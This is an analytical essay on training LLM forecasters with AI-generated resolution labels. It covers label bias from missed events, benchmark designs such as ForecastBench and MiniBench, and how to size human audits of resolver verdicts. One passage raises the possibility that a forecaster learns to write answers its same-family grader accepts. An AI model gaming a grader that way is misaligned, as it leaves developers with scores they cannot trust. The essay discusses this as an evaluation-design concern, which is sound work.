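The reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer without a readable probability earned −1, the worst possible reward. To keep training stable, an automatic scorer also deducted reward for gibberish and could add some for a good explanation. Standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, which makes large errors count for too little. The share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% was 39.3% with this division and 7.9% without it.

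*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used model-made labels for all 5,120 of its training questions. The pipeline froze a collection of news at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about later events, so the question writer did not know the answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then searched news and archives from after the cutoff and labelled each question. The pipeline excluded articles with missing or ambiguous dates and discarded questions that Gemini could not resolve with high confidence. The reward for the forecaster, Qwen3-32B, was the logarithm of the probability it gave to Gemini's label.

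A resolver could mislabel a question if it finds no report of an event that did happen. In a blog post about a later model, Foresight V3, Lightning Rod Labs describes a question on whether Capital One would receive regulatory approval to buy Discover by 31 March 2025. The resolver looks for reporting on the decision "or the absence of one" and then produces the label. For a takeover of that size, a lack of reports is good evidence that nothing happened. But the same pipeline would also label questions about events that few newspapers cover, where a lack of reports is weaker evidence.

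### An answer copied from a dated article

Chandak and colleagues have DeepSeek-V3 read a news article and write up to three questions about it, each with a short answer that must appear word for word in the article. For example, one question is which country's goods the US will newly subject to a 25% tariff by the end of July 2025, and the answer is India. The answer therefore comes from a dated document, but a model chose the passage and decided that it settled the question.

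A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked that the article supported each answer and that no other answer was possible. About 60% of the 745,000 draft questions failed. The model then chose the best question from each article and looked for leaks, because more than 40% of the chosen questions contained their own answer. Rewriting fixed or removed about 90% of these, and a search for the exact answer text caught others. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more than training on 30,000 that had gone through leak removal alone.

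To check the labels, Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the questions together with their source articles, and it reproduced 95% of the answers. This is good evidence that the articles support the answers, but the check can't catch errors in the articles themselves, because Qwen3-32B answered from the same articles used to write the questions.

The forecaster, Qwen3-8B, gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. A right answer earns 2 − (1 − q)², which includes a bonus of 1, and a wrong one earns −q². For example, "India" at 30% earns 1.51 if it matches the label and −0.09 if it doesn't. The bonus encourages guessing on hard questions. Without it, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, compared with 4% with it.

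Another model grades the forecaster's answers, deciding for example whether "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Hinton". During training this grader was Qwen3-4B, from the same family as the forecaster, and the forecaster could have learned to write answers that this grader accepts. Chandak and colleagues therefore used Llama-4-Scout to grade the final tests. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers, and the researchers agreed with them in over 95% of the cases checked by hand. Any remaining grading errors would still affect the confidence that the forecaster learns to report. If the grader rejected 5% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, a forecaster that was right 60% of the time would get the highest average reward by reporting 57% confidence.

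### What the forecaster learns when the resolver misses events

Suppose a resolver answers "no" whenever it finds nothing, misses 10% of the events that happened, and makes no other mistakes. Of 1,000 events that each had a 50% chance, about 500 happen and the resolver labels about 450 "yes". If a forecaster cannot tell these events apart and always reports p, its average Brier score against the labels is

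0.45(1 − p)² + 0.55p²

This expected penalty is lowest at p = 0.45, so training teaches the forecaster to report 0.45. The expected logarithmic reward is highest at the same point. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster does best by reporting the true frequency of whatever it is scored against, here the frequency of "yes" labels.

| Forecast | Brier score against the resolver's labels | Brier score against what happened |
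|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 45% | 0.2475 | 0.2525 |

On a test set labelled by the same resolver, questions forecast at 45% would resolve "yes" 45% of the time. The biased forecaster would therefore appear perfectly calibrated and rank above the honest one. The 10% is only an illustration, since Bosse and colleagues found just one mistaken "no" in their check of 100 questions.

Turtel and colleagues argue that errors like these add noise but do not make the reward depend on the forecaster, because Gemini never sees the forecasts. They also point out that a resolver has information from after the event, unlike an ordinary AI judge that rereads what the forecaster read. Both points are sound, and the forecaster can't influence its own label or earn reward by persuading the resolver. But resolving questions after the event prevents only this kind of circularity. Gemini's tendencies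 are the same in every label, and the forecaster can learn them without Gemini seeing its answers.

Even random errors would affect the forecasts. If 5% of labels were flipped at random in both directions, an event with a 90% chance would get a "yes" label 86% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would get it 14% of the time. Training on these labels would pull both forecasts towards 50%. With more questions, the forecaster would learn the wrong frequencies more precisely.

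Missed events are harder to correct afterwards because a resolver misses some kinds more often than others. Suppose it misses 2% of election results but 30% of obscure agency reports. A forecaster trained on its labels would then give 49% to an election result with a 50% chance, and 35% to an agency report with the same chance. Raising every forecast by the same factor could not correct both. Turtel and colleagues list biases and coverage gaps in their automated pipeline among the study's limitations, but they report no human check of Gemini's labels.

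Discarding unclear questions can create the opposite bias. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models find information, prompts its resolver to mark a question as unresolvable if the event is "not reported". Suppose a resolver with this rule finds clear evidence for 90% of the events that happened and 60% of those that didn't. Out of 100 events with a 50% chance, it keeps 45 labelled "yes" and 30 labelled "no". Every label is correct, but the forecaster learns to give such events a 60% chance instead of 50%. Turtel and colleagues do not report how often missing reports led Gemini to answer "no" and how often they led to a discarded question, so any bias in their labels could go in either direction.

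Chandak and colleagues' main set avoids missed events because each question begins with something a newspaper reported. But the questions also reveal part of the future. Asking which country will face a new tariff implies that some country will. A forecaster trained on such questions gets little practice at judging whether an event will happen at all. This may be why training on them alone did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus questions. The final training set also included 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions. The researchers found that the model did well on that format only when they presented these questions in separate batches.

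### Labels without a resolver's judgement

Some outcomes can be resolved with arithmetic alone. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, trained a model to predict jumps in a published index of supply disruptions. The label is "yes" if the index rises in a month by at least one standard deviation of its past changes. No model judges the outcome, and a search that finds nothing can't produce a "no". Errors in the index would still affect the reward, and few of the questions people care about have such an index.

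Another shortcut is to train on a forecast instead of the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes small models trained on 512 Polymarket questions, with the current price treated as the correct answer. The price is available immediately and is less random than a single yes-or-no outcome. But the reward then measures agreement with traders, so a model that correctly disagrees with them loses reward.

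Developers can also wait for real outcomes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses Polymarket and Kalshi questions that resolve only after the forecaster has finished searching, so the forecaster can search the live web without finding the answer. This removes the need to filter old news by date, but some questions take months to resolve.

### Results on questions that others resolved

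Both projects tested their forecasters on questions whose answers came from elsewhere. The table gives Lightning Rod's results as Brier scores.

| Test | Who resolved it | Questions | Before training | After training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, 2025 | Polymarket | 1,265 | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price: 0.151 |
| *Future-as-Label*, generated questions | Gemini | 500 | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 |
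| *Future-as-Label*, human-written questions | Metaculus | 293 | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Foresight-32B, live test | Polymarket | 251 | 0.253 | 0.199 | Market price: 0.170 |

The forecaster in *Future-as-Label* improved by 0.068 on the Metaculus questions, up from 0.045. If it had learned mainly to imitate Gemini's verdicts, the improvement should have shrunk on those questions, so this is strong evidence that most of what it learned was about events.

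The tests are less informative about calibration. Calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and how often the events came true, fell by almost the same amount on both sets, from 0.173 to 0.060 on Gemini's labels and from 0.218 to 0.104 on Metaculus. The remaining error is larger on Metaculus, but it was larger before training too, and the Metaculus set is smaller, which tends to inflate this measure. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that the forecaster learned some of Gemini's tendencies.

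Qwen3 may also have known some of the answers already. The test questions in *Future-as-Label* start in February 2025, but the model came out in April. Chandak and colleagues note that it has no official knowledge cutoff, so they tested only on events from May onwards. Remembered answers would also have helped Qwen3 before its forecasting training, so they are unlikely to explain the whole improvement in *Future-as-Label*.

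The live test avoids this problem, because Lightning Rod Labs recorded all forecasts on 25 July 2025 and collected the outcomes a month later. The company ran the test itself, but Polymarket supplied the answers. Almost 70% of Foresight-32B's training data was synthetic. Lightning Rod Labs reports that a later model, Foresight V3, reached first place in March 2026 on Prophet Arena, a leaderboard where the University of Chicago scores models as events resolve. It also reports that Foresight V4 had a Brier score of 0.163 on Polymarket questions from early 2026, compared with 0.178 for GPT-5.4, but it doesn't give the market price for those questions.

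It is hard to tell how much the model-made labels contributed to the 2025 result. Training on the 10,000 Polymarket questions alone improved the score from 0.215 to 0.199. Turtel and colleagues reached the final 0.190 after both adding the generated questions and combining seven answers to each test question. A second model trained on the larger set, apparently without combining answers, scored 0.192, so the generated questions probably helped, though that model's different training algorithm may explain some of the gain.

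Chandak and colleagues' own test had 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets not used for training. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had to find the answers by searching the web, and the researchers then removed bad questions by hand. Their trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. It was the most accurate model they tested on 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark. On 449 Metaculus questions, it improved but still trailed a few larger models. Xu et al. (*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, 2026) note that nobody has tested their model with real money or in expert tournaments.

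None of these results rules out a small bias from missed events. If 30% of events happen and the resolver misses a tenth of those, the forecasts will be 3 percentage points too low on average. On the 293 Metaculus questions, chance could produce a gap of nearly 5 points between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. On the 1,265 Polymarket questions, chance could produce a gap of about 2.4 points, so a 3-point shortfall should show up. Turtel and colleagues published that test set with their model's forecasts, so outsiders can check for it.

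A shortfall could also have other causes, such as a tendency the model had before training. A developer could isolate the effect of the labels by training two copies of a model on the same Polymarket questions, one with the market's settlements and the other with a resolver's verdicts, and comparing their average forecasts. Neither project reports such an experiment.

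## Outside data and human audits

Turtel and colleagues' supply-disruption forecaster learned from a published index, so no model had to judge what had happened. The forecasting benchmarks ForecastBench and MiniBench also get outcomes from outside sources, which limits the questions they can include. A developer who wants questions like the one about report Y still needs a resolver that reads and judges evidence, and people to check some of its verdicts.

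### How ForecastBench settles its questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. At publication, it drew from a bank of 6,435 questions. Of these, 2,060 came from Polymarket, Metaculus and two other forecasting sites. Software had generated the other 4,375 from sources such as share prices, US economic statistics and ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. The benchmark still combines both kinds, according to Epoch AI.

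For a market question, the benchmark copies the platform's resolution, including any mistake in it. If the question bank had included Polymarket's contract on whether Strategy would sell bitcoin by 31 May, the recorded answer would have been "no", although the company did sell by then.

Karger and colleagues also score forecasts on market questions that are still open, using the squared distance between the forecast and the crowd's forecast from the previous day. If an event has a 70% chance but the crowd gave it 50%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.04, which is worse than the score of 0 for a forecast of 50%.

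| Forecast | Score while the question is open | Average score after it resolves |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, copied from the crowd | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Copying the crowd therefore scores best until the question resolves. Karger and colleagues point out that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears, so the problem should shrink with time. Their leaderboard can also show resolved questions separately.

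Some models saw the crowd's forecast before giving their own. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on market questions with the crowd's forecast and 0.133 without it (lower is better). Much of this improvement may be real, because crowds often have useful information. But open questions were scored against a later forecast from the same crowd, so the model could also improve its score just by staying close to the forecast it had seen.

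Software writes dataset questions from a fixed template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. On that date, it fetches the new figure and compares it with the threshold. If the data's publisher later revises the figure, the software resolves the question again. For example, a first count of 108 protests against a threshold of 110 gives "no", but if late reports raise the count to 112, the answer changes to "yes". A language model, GPT-4o-mini, helps filter out poor questions but doesn't help resolve them.

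Templates limit the variety of questions, and none would produce the question about report Y. ACLED alone supplies 74% of the dataset questions in the bank. The benchmark reduces this imbalance by drawing equally from each source, but questions built from one series still tend to resemble each other. Forecasters also answer each dataset question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. In the comparison with human forecasters, 422 dataset scores came from up to four dates per question. If scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, those 422 provide only about as much information as 422/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 169 independent scores.

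Half of the questions in each set of 1,000 combine two other questions, and models forecast every combination of outcomes. These pairs test whether a model understands how events are related, but they add no new outcomes, and an error in resolving one question carries over to every pair that includes it.

Bosse and colleagues criticise benchmarks built on recurring data for producing highly correlated or relatively trivial questions. They were promoting their own alternative, but the criticism is fair for the dataset half of ForecastBench. ForecastBench gets most of its variety from the market half, where it depends on other people's verdicts.

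Karger and colleagues give no error rate for the dataset questions or the market questions in their account of how questions resolve. They have published their code and data, so an outsider could rerun the dataset resolutions. Checking the market resolutions would take the same human work as auditing Polymarket or Metaculus directly.

### MiniBench and Metaculus's main tournament

MiniBench is a series of two-week tournaments for forecasting bots, each with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. According to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, software creates and resolves the questions from public data such as US economic statistics, Google Trends, share prices and Metaculus itself. Metaculus planned to add questions written by language models later. Its summer 2026 announcement describes creation and resolution as "fully automated" but no longer lists the sources,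 so it is unclear whether Metaculus has added those questions. If it has, a model may now have to read news to resolve some questions instead of looking up a number.

*MiniBench* gives bot developers quick feedback, but Metaculus says on its page that the questions are shorter, less diverse and fewer. Metaculus also expects the results to be "slightly noisier" because of the automation. Its descriptions don't give an error rate or explain the resolver in more detail.

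It is also unclear who can correct a MiniBench resolution. Under the site-wide rules in Metaculus' *FAQ*, only administrators can resolve questions. Users can report a mistake to the administrators, who can resolve the question again. The FAQ does not mention MiniBench, and this rule does not fit a fully automated tournament.

The main bot tournament runs three times a year with $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus has its own writers produce and select the questions.

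| | ForecastBench | MiniBench | Main bot tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 every two weeks | About 60 every two weeks | 300–500 per season |
| Source of the questions | Forecasting sites and data templates | Software using public data | Metaculus's writers and main site |
| Who or what settles them | The original site, or the latest data | Software | Metaculus administrators |
| How a correction happens | The site or the data's publisher changes its answer | Not explained | Users alert an administrator |
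| Error rate in the descriptions above | None | None | None |

The main tournament can cover a wider range of events, but its questions fail more often than FutureSearch's. In spring 2026, Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions (9.2%), whereas FutureSearch's system annulled 0.3% of its questions. Metaculus's administrators have more reasons to annul. The FAQ separates "ambiguous" questions, where nobody can establish what happened, from "annulled" ones, where the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. It also warns about questions that could realistically resolve only as "yes" or void, because nothing would establish a "no".

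Of those 30 annulled questions, 29 were among the 227 that only bots answered. The other was among the 100 that ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, also answered. Metaculus chose the Pros' questions largely at random, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Metaculus does not explain it. The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it in the comments, so they may have spotted unclear wording in time for someone to fix it. Staff may also have replaced faulty questions.

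With so few questions, one wrong resolution can matter. Metaculus compared a team of ten bots with the Pros on 99 questions, and the Pros led by an average of 1.25 points. On a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score relative to the Pros is

100 × ln(bots' probability of yes / Pros' probability of yes)

and for "no" the formula uses the probabilities of "no". If the bots said 80% and the Pros 90%, the bots would score −11.8 if the answer was "yes" and +69.3 if it was "no". Recording the wrong answer would therefore move the average over 99 questions by 0.82 points, about two-thirds of the Pros' lead. Metaculus already treats that lead as statistically insignificant, but its interval does not allow for wrong resolutions.

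In a 60-question MiniBench, the same mistake would move the average by 1.35 points. A resolver that is right 99% of the time has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 60 questions. Looking up numbers should cause fewer isolated mistakes than interpreting news, but a programming error could affect every question from one template. An auditor should therefore check at least one question per template, since a random sample could miss a template.

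### How many verdicts to check

FutureSearch's 1,499 questions had no templates, so a random sample is a better starting point. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues measured, checking 100 takes about 22 hours. If n of N questions are drawn at random and the true error rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is

√( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

The second fraction is the finite-population correction. It reduces the uncertainty because each check leaves fewer unknown verdicts, and it reaches zero when the auditor has checked them all. For a 95% margin of e, set 1.96 standard errors equal to e and solve for n:

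n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N), where n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

For p = 0.05 and e = 0.01, n₀ is 1,825. With N = 1,499, the correction reduces this to about 823 questions, or 178 hours of work.

| Questions checked | Hours of work | Margin at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | ±4.1 points |
| 200 | 43 | ±2.8 points |
| 350 | 76 | ±2.0 points |
| 823 | 178 | ±1.0 point |
| 1,499 | 325 | None |

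The margin for 100 questions is only approximate, because with so few errors the real interval is lopsided, as FutureSearch's was.

The correction applies only if the developer wants the error rate for these 1,499 questions. To estimate the resolver's error rate on similar future questions, the developer would need all 1,825 checks, more than the set contains. Checking the whole set would still leave a margin of ±1.1 points on that estimate.

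These calculations also assume that the auditor is always right. If the resolver is wrong on 5% of questions and the auditor makes unrelated mistakes on 1%, they will disagree on 5.9%. A second person should therefore look at each disagreement, which adds little work because there are so few. If the auditor repeats a fifth of the resolver's errors, those stay hidden, and an error rate of 5% will look like 4%.

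### Why unanimous verdicts need checking too

Reviewing only the questions where the AI judges disagreed can miss most of the errors, even though those questions have the highest error rate. FutureSearch's three main agents split on 131 questions and agreed on 1,368. If 15% of the split verdicts and 4% of the unanimous ones were wrong, there would be about 20 errors among the split verdicts and 55 among the unanimous ones. Someone who reviewed every split verdict would need 28 hours and would correct the 20 errors but find none of the other 55.

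To estimate the overall error rate, an auditor can sample both groups and weight each by its size:

overall rate = (1,368/1,499) × unanimous rate + (131/1,499) × split rate

With the error rates above, assigning about 85 of 100 checks to unanimous verdicts and 15 to split ones gives the most precise estimate. This would reduce the variance by only about 6% compared with drawing 100 questions from the whole set. The main benefit is separate estimates for the two groups, which show whether unanimous verdicts are accurate enough to justify the system's reliance on them.

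A developer who also wants to correct errors could review all 131 split verdicts and a random sample of 710 unanimous ones. This takes 182 hours, four more than the simple random sample. It corrects any errors in the split verdicts and estimates the error rate among the unanimous ones to within one percentage point.

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen verdicts are all correct is approximately (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

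n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or around 40 wrong verdicts among FutureSearch's 1,368. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need about 300 checks without an error, which would take 65 hours.

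### Correcting a score with an audited sample

Even a small audit can improve a benchmark score, because the developer can estimate how much the wrong labels changed it. The method, known as prediction-powered inference, adds two averages:

corrected score = average score on the automated labels, over all questions + average of (score on the auditor's label − score on the automated label), over the audited sample

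If the auditor chooses the sample at random and labels it correctly, the second average is an unbiased estimate of the error in the first. This holds however bad the automated labels are, although worse labels make the estimate less precise.

For example, suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.134 on 1,499 automated labels, and an audit of 100 finds two wrong.

| Forecast | Automated label | Auditor's label | Automated score | Corrected score | Correction |
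|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | No | 0.01 | 0.81 | +0.80 |
| 30% | No | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 | +0.40 |
| The other 98 | Correct | Same | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 |

The average correction is 1.20/100 = 0.012, so the corrected score is 0.146, with a 95% margin of about ±0.017. That margin is rough because it is based on only two errors, but it is wider than the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in Bosse and colleagues' study. Using only the 100 audited questions, without the automated labels, would widen the margin to about ±0.043, judging by the interval they report for Gemini's score.

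The same audit can estimate the gap between two forecasters more precisely than either score alone. Suppose the second forecaster gave 80% and 30% on the two mislabelled questions and trails by an average of 0.015 on the automated labels. Correcting the first label reduces the leader's advantage on that question by 0.20. Correcting the second makes no difference, because both forecasters gave 30%. The average lead falls by 0.002, to 0.013. When two models make similar forecasts, most label errors cancel out, so an audit needs fewer questions to compare them.

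An auditor can improve the comparison further by sampling more heavily from questions where the forecasts differ. The auditor must then divide each correction by that question's chance of selection, add up the results, and divide the total by 1,499. A plain average would give split verdicts far too much weight if the auditor checked all of them but few unanimous ones.

Questions that should have been void have no correct score, so the developer needs to handle them separately. The developer can use the audit to estimate the total score on valid questions and the number of valid questions, then divide the total by the number. In FutureSearch's check, two of the four errors involved questions that should have been void.

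### What each safeguard makes independent

An audit is one of several ways to make a verdict depend less on the system that produced it. The table compares six safeguards and shows which dependence each one removes.

| Safeguard | Dependence it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors who do not see the verdict | The auditor's answer no longer depends on the resolver's | Both miss the same page |
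| Separate searches | One judge's evidence no longer depends on another's | The judges misread different pages in the same way |
| A named primary source | The verdict no longer depends on search rankings or second-hand reports | The source is wrong, late or unavailable |
| Saved evidence | The check no longer depends on what a web page shows today | The resolver never saved the right page |
| Planted questions with known answers | The answer key no longer depends on the judges under test | The planted questions are easier than real ones |
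| A route of appeal | The final result no longer depends only on the first resolver | Nobody notices the mistake or has a reason to object |

Hiding the verdict requires no extra resources, but these studies did not measure how it affects audits of AI resolvers. An experiment could show the verdict to half of the auditors and hide it from the rest. With ordinary questions, a reliable comparison would take about 1,500 checks per group if the resolver is wrong 5% of the time and auditors who see its verdict catch only three-fifths of the errors. Far fewer planted questions would be needed because the researcher can attach a wrong verdict to each one. If one group catches 90% of these mistakes and the other 60%, about 30 questions per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

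The closest new evidence on separate searches comes from Metaculus's spring tournament, in which Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups. The differences between their scores could have been due to chance. But the bots were forecasting rather than settling questions, and similar average scores don't show whether they made mistakes on the same questions. A direct test would give the same models the same questions twice, once with shared search results and once with separate searches, and compare how often their errors coincided.

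The evidence is better for a named source with a simple record. In UMA's own test, its bot was almost always right when it queried data feeds for prices and sports results. A named source does little good if an agent cannot use its search form or if the source never publishes the required figures. In FutureSearch's human check, two questions had the second problem, which a person could have discovered before the questions opened.

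Under Metaculus rules, if a question's source vanishes or is otherwise inadequate, human administrators use their discretion to try to replace it with an equivalent one, unless the question forbids it. An automated resolver could also replace a source if the question's criteria named a second one in advance and stated when to use it.

Saved evidence would have helped with the question about road-safety grants, where the resolver saw only the January version of the page. It also lets an auditor tell whether the resolver misread a page or the page changed later. But an auditor who starts from the saved pages has the same blind spots as the resolver, so she should do her own search first. Bosse and colleagues did not measure how much archived copies improved accuracy overall.

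Planted questions can also monitor a resolver between audits. Data series like those behind ForecastBench can easily supply new questions with answers that no language model produced. These questions would mostly test whether the resolver can find numbers, so an operator should add difficult cases that people have checked carefully, such as the OFAC listings that FutureSearch's agents missed. If a resolver gets 10% of such cases wrong, planting 30 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one error. FutureSearch, UMA and Metaculus do not report results from planted questions in their descriptions of their resolvers.

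Appeals bring in people who may know something the resolver missed, but only if those people are watching. In Metaculus's main tournament, bots have only an hour and a half to forecast each question, and a bot's developer may never read it during that time. Yet the FAQ requires stronger evidence for complaints about unclear criteria if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. This protects forecasters from late changes to the rules, but it suits the tournament poorly because most objections are likely to come after closing.

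The number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of the error rate, for the same reason as UMA's count of disputes. A random audit can estimate how many errors appeals miss. Suppose appeals have corrected 15 errors in a set of 1,499 questions, and an audit of 300 original verdicts finds 12 errors, three of which appeals had already corrected. This suggests that appeals catch about a quarter of the errors and that the set originally contained about 60.
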